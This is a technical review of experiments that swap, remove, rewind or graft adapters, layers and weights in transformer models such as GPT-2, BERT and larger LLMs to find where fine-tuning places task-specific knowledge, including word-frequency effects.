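The separate adapter sets that Qin and colleagues trained suggest a more direct design. An experimenter could train one full set for laptops and another for restaurants, both on the same frozen GPT-2, and then swap the modules one layer at a time. All twelve swaps would start from the same restaurant model, and no module would have to serve both tasks. Differences between layers would then reflect where ordinary adapter training had put the task's vocabulary. The drawback is that each module would have been trained with eleven others from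 its own task, so a swapped module might fit the others less well than in the original experiment.

In Zhang and colleagues' method, a new task can reuse old modules in some layers and add new ones in others, and their experiment helps decide where to add new ones. If a network has room for only one private module, the restaurant scores suggest that a late one will do more to separate the two tasks' vocabularies. This result doesn't establish where GPT-2 keeps its knowledge of a task.

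### How stable the results are likely to be

The published scores have no error bars and cover only one pair of tasks. Qin and colleagues provide some evidence about random variation. They used the same kind of GPT-2 and adapters, and trained each method five times with different random seeds. The spread in the average score for Zhang and colleagues' method on description tasks was only 0.2 to 0.3 points. Zhang and colleagues warn users of their code that results can differ between devices and software versions, but say their findings still hold.

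The starting scores in the swap experiment are a second check. Before the swap, the output of all twelve separately trained networks had a similarity near 95 to the restaurant data and near 60 to the laptop data, so retraining with the new module in a different layer evidently had little effect on the text.

Neither check measures how much the effect of the swap varies between training runs, which is the variation that matters most. Training adjusts an intact network to write good restaurant text, so different runs tend to reach similar scores. But it doesn't adjust the network to work with the old laptop module in layer $k$, so two runs that write almost identical text before the swap could respond quite differently to it. Repeating the swap with several seeds would measure this variation.

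The difference between a 1.4-point loss at layer 3 and a 14.7-point loss at layer 11 is probably too large to come from random variation alone. Smaller differences are less certain, especially between neighbouring layers. The scores don't establish that layer 9 has more influence on laptop vocabulary than layer 10, or that the true peak for restaurants is at layer 11 rather than layer 12.

Task order may also matter. Across four sequences of description tasks, Qin and colleagues found that Zhang and colleagues' method had final scores ranging from 47.6 to 49.6 on restaurants and from 71.1 to 73.1 on laptops. These ranges are several times the spread between seeds, though they are for single tasks rather than averages. The swap experiment used only one order, with laptops first.

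In the reverse experiment, the model would learn restaurants first, and the experimenter would put the restaurant module back while the model wrote about laptops. If the effect again rose towards layer 11, that would suggest that depth itself is responsible. A different pattern across layers would suggest that the result depends on what these particular tasks require. Qin and colleagues didn't run this test or repeat the original swap, although they adopted the word-frequency similarity between tasks as a starting point for choosing which modules to reuse.

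The tasks are also unusually alike in form, since each turns a list of attributes into a short text. Zhang and colleagues trained their method on other tasks too, including writing database queries, where the output has a strict syntax and takes much of its vocabulary from the input. A private module for queries might have to change the structure of the output more than its choice of words, so the layers with the largest effect could be different. It is also unclear how the pattern would carry over to a larger model. Layer 11 is the second-to-last layer of the smallest GPT-2, but in a model with several times as many layers, a layer near the end could be several layers from the last.

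## Does removing or rewinding a module point to the same layers?

Removing a module and swapping it can point to different layers, because removal tests whether the model needs a layer's adaptation, while a swap tests whether that adaptation is specific to one task. Suppose laptop and restaurant descriptions both need shorter sentences than GPT-2 normally writes, and each task's adapter in layer 6 shortens them. Removing either adapter would damage the output, but replacing it with the other task's adapter would change little. A swap can also do more damage than removal, because later layers may be able to make up for a missing adapter but not for one that pushes the output towards the wrong task.

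In GPT-2, swapping modules reduced similarity to the restaurant data most at layer 11. Removing adapters also tends to do the most damage in late layers, but removing or rewinding whole layers often points to different layers.

### Removing adapters

Houlsby and colleagues trained adapters in a 12-layer BERT on two classification tasks. In MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In CoLA, it judges whether a sentence is grammatical. They then removed the adapters from each unbroken run of layers in turn, from a single layer up to all twelve, and measured accuracy without retraining.

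Removing the adapters from any one layer lowered accuracy by at most 2%. Removing all of them reduced it to 37% on MNLI and 69% on CoLA, the scores a model would get by always giving the most common answer. With all its adapters, a model of this kind scored 83.7% on MNLI, so removing them all lowered accuracy by more than half. Twelve losses of at most 2% add up to at most 24%, so when one layer's adapters are removed, the others must partly compensate. Testing one layer at a time therefore understates each layer's importance as part of a group.

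The lower adapters mattered less, and removing those in layers 1 to 5 (0 to 4 in the paper's numbering) barely affected performance on MNLI. Houlsby and colleagues suggest that lower layers extract features that many tasks share, while higher layers build features specific to one task. Their results from ordinary fine-tuning fit this only in part. On 17 other classification tasks, training only some of the top layers did slightly better on average than training all twelve (74.0 against 73.7). But across the GLUE tests, performance fell sharply as they trained fewer layers. On MNLI, training just the top layer gave 77.8%, compared with 84.4% for training the whole network.

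In *AdapterDrop*, Rücklé, Geigle and colleagues (2020) trained RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, with no adapters in the first five layers. It kept 97.1% of the original performance, averaged over eight GLUE tasks. When they instead left a random number of lower layers without adapters in each training batch, the model kept 95.4% with the first five layers empty. Both kinds of model had learned to work without the missing adapters, so removing adapters from a model trained in the usual way would probably reduce performance more.

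The result also varies by task. Rücklé and colleagues tested a related system that combines adapters from several tasks, removing it from the transformer's early layers. On a small test of whether one sentence implies another, they could remove it from the first five layers before it did worse than a single-task adapter. On CoLA, it did worse once they removed it from layer 1 alone. They connect this to evidence that some linguistic tasks rely heavily on the first layers.

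In another of their experiments, using the same adapter weights in all twelve layers lowered the average score only from 85.35 to 83.0. Most of what adapters do for these tasks therefore doesn't require different weights at different depths, although the same weights can have different effects in different layers because each layer receives different activations. Even if an ablation shows that an adapter matters more in layer 11 than in layer 3, its weights may not hold anything that could only be learned in layer 11.

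The output in all these tasks is a label or a score. In the GPT-2 experiment the model writes text, and the closest parallel is an ablation by Pal, Kanoulas and de Rijke (2022), in *Parameter-Efficient Abstractive Question Answering over Tables or Text*. Their model, BART, has a 12-layer encoder that reads the question and its source material, and a 12-layer decoder that writes the answer. They removed adapters from both halves, starting at layer 1 of each. Scores on two sets of questions about tables dropped sharply only when the last adapters were removed. On questions about stories, the drop came one layer earlier.

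When Pal and colleagues varied the encoder and decoder adapters separately, removing the encoder's last adapter reduced scores substantially whatever remained in the decoder. The encoder's last layer is only halfway through the whole computation, and it probably matters because every decoder layer reads its output. A late layer in BART's encoder is therefore a poor match for layer 11 of GPT-2, which would matter for a different reason, if it matters at all. Pal and colleagues don't say whether they retrained the model after each removal. If they did, their results show which adapters are sufficient for learning the task, as in *AdapterDrop*, not which ones a fully trained model relies on.

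### Removing whole layers

Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021), in *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, seem to contradict all this. They fine-tuned three models on twelve language-understanding tasks, then sent the activation from an intermediate layer straight to the part that chooses the answer, skipping every layer above. In RoBERTa and ALBERT, they could often discard the top few layers with almost no loss. When classifying reviews as positive or negative, RoBERTa scored 96.1 with all its layers and 95.5 without the top four, with no further training.

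Removing the adapter from a late BERT layer returns the layer to the processing it learned in pretraining, which helped predict missing words, whereas removing the whole layer leaves the activation unchanged. If the answer is already available by layer 8, the later layers only need to preserve it. Discarding them would then be harmless, but returning them to their pretrained behaviour could spoil the answer. On this account, late adapters matter partly because they stop the frozen layers from processing the activation as they did in pretraining.

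The activations support this explanation. Using CKA, Phang and colleagues found that the late layers of fine-tuned RoBERTa and ALBERT had activations similar to one another but unlike those of any layer in the original model. Fine-tuning had evidently changed these layers a great deal, even though they then contributed little. Phang and colleagues suggest that residual connections make it easy for a layer to contribute little, because a layer that adds almost nothing passes its input on. The changes in lower layers did matter, since a new answer-choosing part trained on the original model's activations did far worse at every layer than one trained on the fine-tuned model's activations.

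The first layer can do essential work that doesn't need to change for a new task. Skipping any single layer of fine-tuned RoBERTa usually made little difference, but skipping layer 1 could hurt performance badly, for example on CoLA. But Houlsby and colleagues could remove the adapters from layers 1 to 5 on MNLI with almost no loss in performance.

This account may not extend to every model. ELECTRA, the third model Phang and colleagues tested, performed extremely poorly when they discarded almost any number of top layers. They suspect its pretraining is responsible, since ELECTRA learns to detect replaced words instead of predicting missing ones. GPT-2's late layers are also less likely to be idle than a classifier's, because GPT-2 has to choose among tens of thousands of tokens at every step. Removing adapters and whole layers from the same model would test the explanation directly, but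 neither group did this.

### Rewinding a module

Rewinding swaps a module for an earlier version of itself. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) applied it to image-recognition networks trained from random starting weights. After training, they reset one layer to its starting values, left the others unchanged and measured the error. They call a layer "critical" if the reset ruins performance and "ambient" if it makes almost no difference.

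Zhang, Bengio and Singer found that only the first layer was critical in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They could reset the other layers to their random starting values, but when they drew new random values for any layer, accuracy fell to the level of guessing. The original values probably worked because the rest of the network had been trained alongside them. A rewound module therefore has an advantage over a module from another task, which the neighbouring layers were never trained with.

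In deeper networks of the VGG type, the critical layers were again near the input. In ResNets, which have residual connections like those in transformers, critical layers occurred throughout the network. Harder tasks also made more layers sensitive. Resetting one block of a 50-layer ResNet raised its error from 8.4% to an average of 9.8% when the task had 10 classes of image, and from 34.7% to 38.5% on the much harder ImageNet. (These averages leave out the first block of each stage, where the residual connection is not a plain copy.)

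Image networks thus tend to have critical layers near the input, while BERT's most important adapters are near the output. The difference may come from the weights each network starts with. Resetting an image network's first layer to random weights destroys everything the layer has learned, but the first layer of a pretrained BERT already processes text well before fine-tuning. Removing an adapter is nearly the same as rewinding it, so the ablation by Houlsby and colleagues in effect tests rewinding to the pretrained model. The image results are therefore weak evidence about where fine-tuning puts task knowledge in a transformer.

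As with the adapters, layers that are dispensable one at a time may not be dispensable together. In a 152-layer ResNet, Zhang, Bengio and Singer could reset any one of the ambient layers, but resetting all of them together did not leave a good model. With a different grouping, they could reset about half of the layers at once. Whether a layer is dispensable depends on the state of the others, so the layers that are dispensable individually don't add up to a part of the network that the task never uses.

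### Measuring how critical a module is

A full reset gives only one measurement per module. Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019), in *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, also measured how far back a module can go before performance suffers. Let $\theta_i^0$ be the starting weights of module $i$ and $\theta_i^F$ its final weights. The points on the straight line between them are

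$$\theta_i^{\alpha}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_i^0+\alpha\,\theta_i^F,$$

so $\alpha=1$ is the trained module and $\alpha=0$ the fully rewound one. All other modules keep their final weights. The criticality of module $i$ is

$$\mu_{i,\epsilon}=\min_{0\le\alpha,\sigma\le1}\left\{\frac{\alpha^2\,\lVert\theta_i^F-\theta_i^0\rVert_F^2}{\sigma^2}\;:\;\mathbb{E}_{u}\big[\text{training error with }\theta_i^{\alpha}+u\big]\le\epsilon\right\},$$

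where $u$ is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each weight. The condition requires the average training error to stay within a limit $\epsilon$. Criticality is low if the module can go most of the way back to its start and tolerate a lot of noise when it gets there.

Suppose two modules each moved a distance of 10 during training. The first stays within the error limit at $\alpha=0.1$ with noise of 0.5, and no other choice of $\alpha$ and noise gives a lower criticality, so its criticality is $0.01\cdot100/0.25=4$. The second can be rewound only to $\alpha=0.8$, with noise of 0.1, so its criticality is $0.64\cdot100/0.01=6{,}400$. The difference comes entirely from how the network responds to the change, since both modules moved the same distance.

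In the image networks, looking for the layers whose weights moved the most can't replace these tests. Chatterji and colleagues measured how much the change in each module's weights can stretch an input, and found no difference between critical and non-critical modules of an 18-layer ResNet. Zhang, Bengio and Singer had already tried the typical change per weight and the largest change in any weight, and neither clearly matched the effect of a reset. The overall pattern of stretching in each weight matrix (its spectrum) also looked alike for critical and non-critical modules.

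A large change in the weights can affect the output less than a small one, because later layers can amplify changes in some directions and be insensitive to changes in others. This reasoning applies to transformers, although neither paper tested them. It suggests that the size of an adapter's weights would be a poor guide to which layer holds the vocabulary of restaurant descriptions.

Chatterji and colleagues designed their measure to predict how well an architecture will do on new data, rather than to locate task knowledge. They add up the criticality of all modules, and the total ranks architectures better than earlier measures did. Like removal, criticality shows that a module's trained values matter but not which task they serve.

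### Swapping and zeroing in the same GPT-2

All the comparisons so far are between different models, tasks and kinds of module. In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) both swapped and removed the same components of one model, the smallest GPT-2, though they swapped activations rather than weights. As the model reads a prompt, they replace the output of one of its 24 attention and feed-forward blocks at the position where it must give the answer. The replacement is either that block's output for another prompt or zeros.

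Each prompt has a correct next token and a chosen wrong one, and the score $Y$ is the difference between the model's raw scores for the two. With $Y'$ for the score after the change, the effect is

$$S=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-Y')^2\big]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

The squared difference between the scores of two unrelated prompts averages $2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)$, so an effect of 1 means that changing one block disturbs the score as much as replacing the entire prompt would. Guo and colleagues treat anything above 1 as a sign that the change has broken the computation. They subtract the effect of zeroing from the effect of swapping, and a positive difference means that the wrong content disturbs the score more than no content does.

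On questions about facts, the feed-forward block in layer 1 had by far the largest swap effect, 0.181. Zeroing the same block had an effect of 0.078. For the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", the model's first choice was the correct answer, "Yahoo". After Guo and colleagues inserted the block's output for "Cologne Carnival can be found in", "Yahoo" fell to 95th place.

They report that the block ranks first of 24 under swapping and only ninth under zeroing, but in an appendix to the same paper, they state that zeroing also ranks it first. The two statements may rest on different scores. Elsewhere in the paper, the ranking by zeroing uses the average fall in $Y$, in which rises and falls can cancel, while the formula above squares each change. Replacing the block's output with its average over all prompts, a gentler way to remove information, also ranks the block first. The size of the gap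 between swapping and zeroing is better supported than the difference in rank.

Guo and colleagues also tried other replacements on two blocks. The effects on factual questions were:

| Replacement for the block's output | Feed-forward, layer 1 | Attention, layer 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Output for a similar factual prompt | 0.181 | 0.044 |
| Output for a random factual prompt | 0.202 | 0.048 |
| Output for a prompt from another task | 0.196 | 0.083 |
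| Random noise | 0.101 | 0.033 |
| Average output | 0.103 | 0.027 |
| Zero | 0.078 | 0.009 |

(The average-output figures and the zero figure for layer 10 come from a repeat of the experiment, in which the similar-prompt effects were 0.170 and 0.038.)

Noise had more than half the effect of a swap in both blocks, even though it contains no information about any prompt. Much of a swap's effect may therefore come from disturbing the network rather than from the content swapped in. The same could be true of adapters, and a control with noise of a suitable size would help separate the two causes.

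Using prompts from another task is the closest match to the exchange between laptops and restaurants. In layer 1, these prompts had about the same effect as random prompts from the same task. In layer 10, they raised the effect from 0.048 to 0.083. So although the early block has the larger effect overall, the replacement's source task matters in the late block. This agrees with the large late effect in the adapter experiment, but it rests on only two blocks. Activations from another task may also be more disruptive because they differ more from what the later layers usually receive.

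The pattern changes with the task. That other task was to complete a sentence with the right name, for example "Anna" after "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to". When Guo and colleagues tested the name task itself, swapping did more harm than zeroing in the attention blocks of layers 10 and 11, by 0.446 and 0.237 respectively. In the feed-forward block of layer 1, zeroing now did more harm than swapping, by 0.122. The same block can therefore carry content that matters for one task and provide general support for another, so a map of the layers from a single task doesn't describe the whole model.

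### What the early block contributes

Guo and colleagues also chose replacement prompts that shared either the subject or the kind of fact with the original. In layer 1, the effect was 0.214 when both differed, 0.172 when the subject was the same and 0.081 when the kind of fact was the same. The block seems mainly to convey which kind of fact is being asked for, such as a person's citizenship or the instrument they play. The attention block in layer 10 had the reverse pattern, with the effect falling from 0.067 to 0.014 when the subject was the same.

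Most of the early block's effect also passes through later blocks. When Guo and colleagues swapped its output but held the late attention and feed-forward outputs at their original values, 82% of the effect disappeared. This makes it more plausible that an old laptop module in layer 1 only signals the task, and that the shared layers above produce the words. Their experiment used the same size of GPT-2, but with single-word answers and no adapters.

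Guo and colleagues compared the two rankings by keeping only the top two blocks from each at the answer position and setting the other 22 to zero. The pair chosen by swapping, the feed-forward block of layer 1 and the attention block of layer 10, gave 70.0% accuracy, compared with 91.2% for the intact model. The pair chosen by zeroing gave 57.4%, slightly worse than the 59.5% average for random pairs. With four blocks, the ranking by zeroing was a little ahead (78.0% against 75.4%), and with eight the two were level at about 81%. The ranking by swapping is clearly better only for choosing a very small set. Even in the two-block test, the other 22 blocks still processed every earlier word in the prompt, so the result doesn't mean that two blocks are enough to recall a fact.

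## Which layers carry the change when whole layers are swapped between models?

To find where full fine-tuning has put a new ability, an experimenter can swap whole layers, instead of adapters, between two models that started from the same pretrained weights. Copying middle layers has worked best for mathematical reasoning in large language models, and copying the lower half has worked best for the skills of a small multiple-choice model. The late layers had the largest effect in the adapter experiment on GPT-2, but not in these swaps. Experiments on smaller parts of the network also suggest that a layer may not be the right unit to swap.

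### Copying layers from a donor to a host

The donor supplies layers and the host receives them. With $\theta_\ell$ for all the weights in layer $\ell$, the new model has

$$\theta_\ell^{\text{new}}=\theta_\ell^{\text{host}}+m_\ell\,\big(\theta_\ell^{\text{donor}}-\theta_\ell^{\text{host}}\big),$$

where $m_\ell$ is 1 for the layers to copy and 0 for the rest. Dankers and Titov used this operation to look for memorised labels, and *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) uses it to combine a safety-tuned model with a multilingual one.

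The direction of the copy matters. Copying fine-tuned layers into the base model tests whether those layers are enough to bring the new ability with them. Copying base layers into the fine-tuned model tests whether it needs its own version of them. When the donor has the ability and the host lacks it, a useful score is the share of the donor's advantage that the host gains:

$$\text{gain kept}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{new}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{host}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{donor}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{host}}}.$$

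### Base models and their instruction-tuned versions

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* compares base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning changed the last layers most. In the largest OLMo2, the CKA similarity between the two versions' activations stayed above 0.98 until about layer 56 of 64, then fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. When the researchers fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter model on a further dataset, its attention weights changed about twice as much in the last layer as in the early ones.

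If the size of the change showed where the new behaviour was, swapping the last layers should matter most. The researchers copied blocks of layers in both directions and found very small effects. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, they report these changes in accuracy for OLMo2-13B:

| Block swapped | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| First 20% of layers | −0.001 |
| Middle layers | +0.003 |
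| Last 20% of layers | −0.002 |

They suggest that late layers are more specific to a task and more tightly coupled to their neighbours, so swapping them does harm. On this reading, middle layers have absorbed new knowledge without displacing the old.

The changes are too small to support this. For their other measurements, the researchers sampled at most 1,000 items from each test set. If they did the same here, the three changes amount to one, three and two questions. If a swap changes whether the model is right on 2% of the questions, the standard error of the change in accuracy is about $\sqrt{0.02/1000}=0.0045$, larger than any of the three changes. With all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, the standard error would be about 0.0012, and only the gain from the middle layers would clearly exceed it.

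The researchers report a similar trend across datasets and models, which is stronger evidence than any one of these scores. But they describe the gains from middle layers as occasional and give no error bars for the swaps.

MMLU is also a poor test here because it mainly measures knowledge from pretraining. If the base and fine-tuned models score almost the same, no block of layers can account for much of a difference. The researchers attribute the small effects to the similarity of the two models. They evaluated the swaps on six test sets, but not on IFEval, the instruction-following test they used elsewhere in the paper. A separate experiment, in which they trained only some of the layers, better supports the claim that new knowledge sits in the middle layers.

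### Reasoning and medical training

In *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) chose donors with an ability that the hosts partly lacked. They used six sets of models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, each set containing a base, an instruction-tuned and a reasoning-trained version. To choose which layers to copy, they measured how similar the activations in different parts of each model were and summarised the pattern as one number per layer. They looked for a run of neighbouring layers where this number differed most between the base and reasoning-trained versions.

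The runs covered 15% to 35% of the network. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the run was layers 16 to 23 of 32 (15 to 22 in the paper's numbering). Copying these layers from the reasoning-trained model into the instruction-tuned one raised average accuracy by 3.2 points on the 87 mathematics problems used to choose them. Accuracy rose by 4.2 and 5.1 points on two years of AIME, a harder mathematics competition. On 413 further problems from the first collection, five of the six hosts improved.

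The effect of a swap clearly depended on the block's position. Blocks as wide as the chosen run lowered accuracy on average if they did not overlap it, and hosts did better the more the block overlapped it. Hosts that received the chosen layers still solved 91.9% of the problems they could solve before the swap, compared with 82.2% for blocks elsewhere. Every block came from the same donor and replaced the same number of layers, so this comparison controls for some of the disruption that any swap causes, but not all of it, because some positions may be more fragile than others. The gains also varied by model, and two of the six hosts got slightly worse on AIME 2024.

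The size of a layer's weight change did not predict whether the layer was useful. Its median rank correlation with the measure used to choose the run of layers was −0.014, and blocks centred on the largest weight changes did worse than the chosen run in all 18 combinations of host and test. Zhang, Bengio and Singer also found that weight change did not match importance when they rewound layers of image networks.

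Lee and colleagues also swapped layers in both directions between UltraMedical, a version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama with medical training, and the instruction-tuned model it came from. Copying UltraMedical's layers 14 to 19 into the instruction-tuned model raised its score on medical exam questions from 63.2% to 69.6%, about two thirds of the way to UltraMedical's 73.0%. But when they put the original versions of those layers into UltraMedical, its score rose to 73.8%, a change small enough to be chance.

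These six layers could therefore transfer much of the medical training, but UltraMedical did not need them. Perhaps other layers had learned overlapping versions of the same skill, or the host's layers work well enough when medically trained layers surround them. The second swap alone would have wrongly suggested that layers 14 to 19 had learned nothing useful.

In another test, Lee and colleagues copied the last eight layers of a reasoning-trained model into UltraMedical. Medical accuracy fell sharply, and the model often repeated itself. A large effect from late layers can therefore mean that the swap has damaged the model's ability to generate text. The same may have happened at layer 11 in GPT-2.

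Donors that have trained for longer don't always work better. Lee and colleagues copied layers 9 to 15 into the base version of OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, from successive stages of its reasoning training. The average gain on the 87 problems reached 14.6 points with the donor from step 20,000, but fell to 6.9 and 8.0 with the last two donors. Co-adaptation could explain the fall, since the layers from those donors had trained for longer with neighbours that the base model lacked. The evidence is noisy, though, because gains in individual runs ranged from −4.6 to 24.1 points.

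*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) also found the largest effect in middle layers. It exchanged attention patterns (how much each token draws on the others) between two checkpoints and left the weights in place. In two model families, exchanging the patterns in a band of middle layers transferred 61% to 73% of a behavioural difference between the checkpoints. Exchanging them in random sets of six layers outside the relevant region transferred less than 30%.

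In one of the families, one layer outside the band transferred 64% to 68% by itself. Together, the band and that layer transferred 88% to 89%, far less than the sum of their separate effects. *Beyond Learning* transplanted modules between Gemma-2-2B and its instruction-tuned version and found that the gain peaked at an intermediate number of modules, so adding more can even reduce the benefit.

### Four specialists in a multiple-choice model

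Copying the lower layers worked best in an experiment by Khan, R and P (2026), in *Altair-Nidhogg*. Their model, Laya, reads a text and a list of options in one pass and picks an option without generating text. It has 28 transformer layers and a small head that scores the options. Khan and colleagues fine-tuned it on general examples to get a plain model. They then trained specialist models on the same examples plus some of a new kind, and copied parts of each specialist into the plain model.

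The table shows the gain kept for four specialists, with 95% intervals. The lower half includes the embeddings, which turn tokens into their starting activations. Both upper blocks include the final normalisation.

| What the specialist learned | Layers 1–14 | Layers 15–28 | Layers 22–28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To cope with misleading option names | 78% [73, 81] | 72% [67, 77] | 5% [3, 7] |
| To sort personnel requests into 12 new categories | 100% [76, 145] | 17% [−27, 47] | 0% [0, 0] |
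| To ignore instructions planted in the text | 44% [11, 80] | 22% [0, 60] | 0% [0, 0] |
| To cope with long filler text | 98% [94, 102] | 19% [13, 27] | −1% [−3, 2] |

For misleading names, the plain model was 32.7% accurate and the specialist 82.3%. Copying the lower half kept 78% of that gain, raising accuracy to about 71%.

The lower half kept the most in all four cases, but the difference is clear only for personnel requests and filler text, since the intervals overlap in the other two. For planted instructions, the specialist was right on about nine more of the 106 test items than the plain model, so 44% and 22% of that gain are only about four items and two. The intervals also account only for the choice of test items, not for variation between training runs. That variation could be substantial here, because a specialist's weights differed from the plain model's only 1.0 to 1.1 times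 as much as the weights of two plain models trained with different random seeds differed from each other.

Either half of the network was nearly enough for misleading names (78% and 72%), while planted instructions seem to need both halves at once (44% and 22%). Neither pair adds up to 100%, so a map that gives each layer a fixed share of a skill can't represent either case.

Khan and colleagues also copied only the scoring head and a related output part. These parts hold about half of the squared weight change, but copying them kept none of the gain, so the size of the change was again a misleading guide to how much of the gain a part would keep.

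This result may differ less from the reasoning result than it seems to. Khan and colleagues did not copy the lowest seven layers alone, so the useful part of the lower half could be layers 8 to 14, in the middle of the network. For misleading names, the upper half kept 72% of the gain while layers 22 to 28 alone kept only 5%, which also suggests that the middle layers matter. It's also unclear how much the embeddings contributed. They account for only about 1% of the squared weight change, but the scoring head shows that this share is a poor guide to their importance.

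### Why the adapter result was different

A late module had a better chance of showing a large effect in GPT-2 than in Laya, because GPT-2 chooses every word it writes while Laya only chooses from a list. An adapter in layer 11 of GPT-2 acts just before the prediction head, and word-frequency similarity measures the choice of words directly.

This can't be the whole explanation, because BERT also reads a text in one pass and gives a label, yet Houlsby and colleagues could remove the adapters from its first five layers with almost no effect on MNLI. The kind of skill probably matters too. Three of Laya's specialists learned to handle unusual input, and it would help to discount filler text or a planted instruction before attention has mixed it with the rest of the input. The restaurant adapter instead had to learn what to write. The personnel specialist fits this explanation less well because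 it learned new categories, although Laya reads the description of each category as part of its input.

The comparisons also differ in design. Khan and colleagues copied half a network between models that had trained on mostly the same examples, whereas Zhang and colleagues exchanged one small module between two different tasks. These two results are not enough to conclude that skills are located in low layers in classifiers and in high layers in text generators.

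### One type of module in every layer

A layer contains several weight matrices, and fine-tuning might change the same kind of matrix in every layer. Shao and Wu (2025), in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, tested this for the output projection by copying that matrix from every layer of a reasoning model into a base model with 1.5 billion parameters. The output projection combines the results of the attention heads before the layer adds them to the residual stream.

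The base model solved 2 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 and the reasoning model solved 7. The base model solved 6 after receiving the reasoning model's output projections. It solved none after receiving the other attention matrices, and none after receiving the feed-forward blocks, which made it write nonsense.

If this held generally, searching by depth would miss the important division, because every layer has an output projection. But the evidence is a gain of only four problems in one small model. In models of about 7 billion parameters, the same swap no longer helped much with difficult mathematics. Shao and Wu suspect this was because the two models' normalisation weights had become too different.

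They also trained a 32-billion-parameter model by updating only the output projections, normalisation, embeddings and prediction head. It matched full fine-tuning on AIME 2024 (36.7%) but scored lower on a set of graduate-level science questions (52.0% against 59.1%). This shows that output projections can learn much of what reasoning requires when most other weights are frozen. As with the single private adapter in GPT-2, ordinary training might put the same ability in other weights.

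### Directions shared by different tasks

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation*, exchanged parts of individual matrices. Any weight matrix is a sum of simple terms,

$$W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Each term takes the part of the input along the matrix's singular vector $v_i$, scales it by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and produces output along the singular vector $u_i$. Yu and colleagues took versions of BERT fine-tuned on different tasks, including judging grammar and recognising positive reviews. They swapped the singular vectors of the 30 strongest terms between models and left the singular values unchanged.

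Swapping the fine-tuned directions between models for different tasks did not significantly reduce performance, and sometimes improved it. Replacing them with the pretrained model's directions also caused almost no loss. Random directions or zeros clearly harmed performance, so the network does depend on these directions. The swap is harmless because fine-tuning hardly rotates them, which leaves models for different tasks with nearly the same ones.

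Most of what moves in a whole-layer swap is therefore common to both models. The task-specific part must be in the strengths, the weaker directions or the small rotations. Yu and colleagues favour the explanation that fine-tuning reweights the strongest terms. They trained only a 300 by 300 block of coefficients per matrix in the last two layers of another model, DeBERTa-V3, and got an average of 86.7 on GLUE, compared with 88.3 for full fine-tuning. But this doesn't isolate the strengths, because the block can also mix the 300 directions with one another.

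Depth still mattered in their experiments, as the directions changed more in deeper layers, and training deeper layers gave better results than training the same number of early ones. Their findings allow for differences between layers, but suggest looking for task-specific knowledge in a small part of each layer.

### Small sets of weights

*Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) abandons the layer as a unit altogether. Its method, skill grafting, decides separately for each weight whether to take the fine-tuned or the pretrained value:

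$$\theta^{\text{graft}}=\gamma\odot\theta^{\text{fine-tuned}}+(1-\gamma)\odot\theta^{\text{pretrained}}.$$

Here $\gamma$ has an entry of 0 or 1 for every weight, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Copying a layer is the special case in which all of a layer's weights have the same entry. The researchers instead searched for a very small set of weights that preserved performance on the task. In RoBERTa, grafting 0.01% of the weights gave an average score of 86.1 on four tasks, compared with 88.2 for the fully fine-tuned model.

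They also trained one model on eight datasets together and found a set of weights for each. The sets overlapped very little, and grafting one mainly helped its own task and closely related tasks. Most of these weights were in the middle layers, except for the news topic classification task. Two tasks can therefore depend on different weights in the same layer. Swapping the whole layer would affect both tasks, and the experimenter could easily conclude that they share a module.

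The search uses examples of the task, so choosing the weights is itself a form of training. The search finds a small set of weights that is sufficient, but the fine-tuned model may also rely on many others. The result also depends on the training method. With AdamW, a common training algorithm, models trained on a single task had no such small sets unless the researchers added a penalty that discourages changes to many weights. When a model learned the eight datasets together, small and largely separate sets appeared even without the penalty. The researchers suggest that having to do well on several tasks at once encourages a network to separate its skills.

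## Where does a transformer keep information about word frequency?

The smallest GPT-2 keeps much of its information about which English words are common in its prediction head, where a list of learned constants makes common words more likely in every context. Several newer models get a similar effect partly from their last feed-forward block. These findings seem to fit the large effect of swapping a late adapter, but the connection is only a hypothesis, because the swap measures which words are common in one task's text and adapter training leaves the prediction head unchanged.

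### Common in English and common in the task

Suppose "the" makes up one word in 20, both in English at large and in laptop descriptions. "Laptop" makes up one word in 50,000 of general text but one in 25 of the descriptions. Training on the laptop task doesn't need to change how often the model writes "the", but it has to make "laptop" 2,000 times as likely. With $f(w)$ for a word's share of general text and $f_A(w)$ for its share of task A's text,

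$$\log f_A(w)=\log f(w)+\log\frac{f_A(w)}{f(w)}.$$

A pretrained model already reflects the first term, general word frequency. Training on the task has to supply the second.

Word-frequency similarity counts every word, so it doesn't separate the two terms. (Both terms concern the words a model writes. The frequency of the words it reads is another matter, and *How is BERT surprised?* (2021) found that this shows most in the lower layers.)

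### A bias in the prediction head

GPT-2's final normalisation rescales the activation and then adds a bias, a list of 768 constants that the model learned in training. With $n(h)$ for the rescaled activation, $b$ for the bias and $w_v$ for the row of the output matrix that belongs to word $v$, the word's score is

$$w_v\cdot\big(n(h)+b\big)=w_v\cdot n(h)+w_v\cdot b.$$

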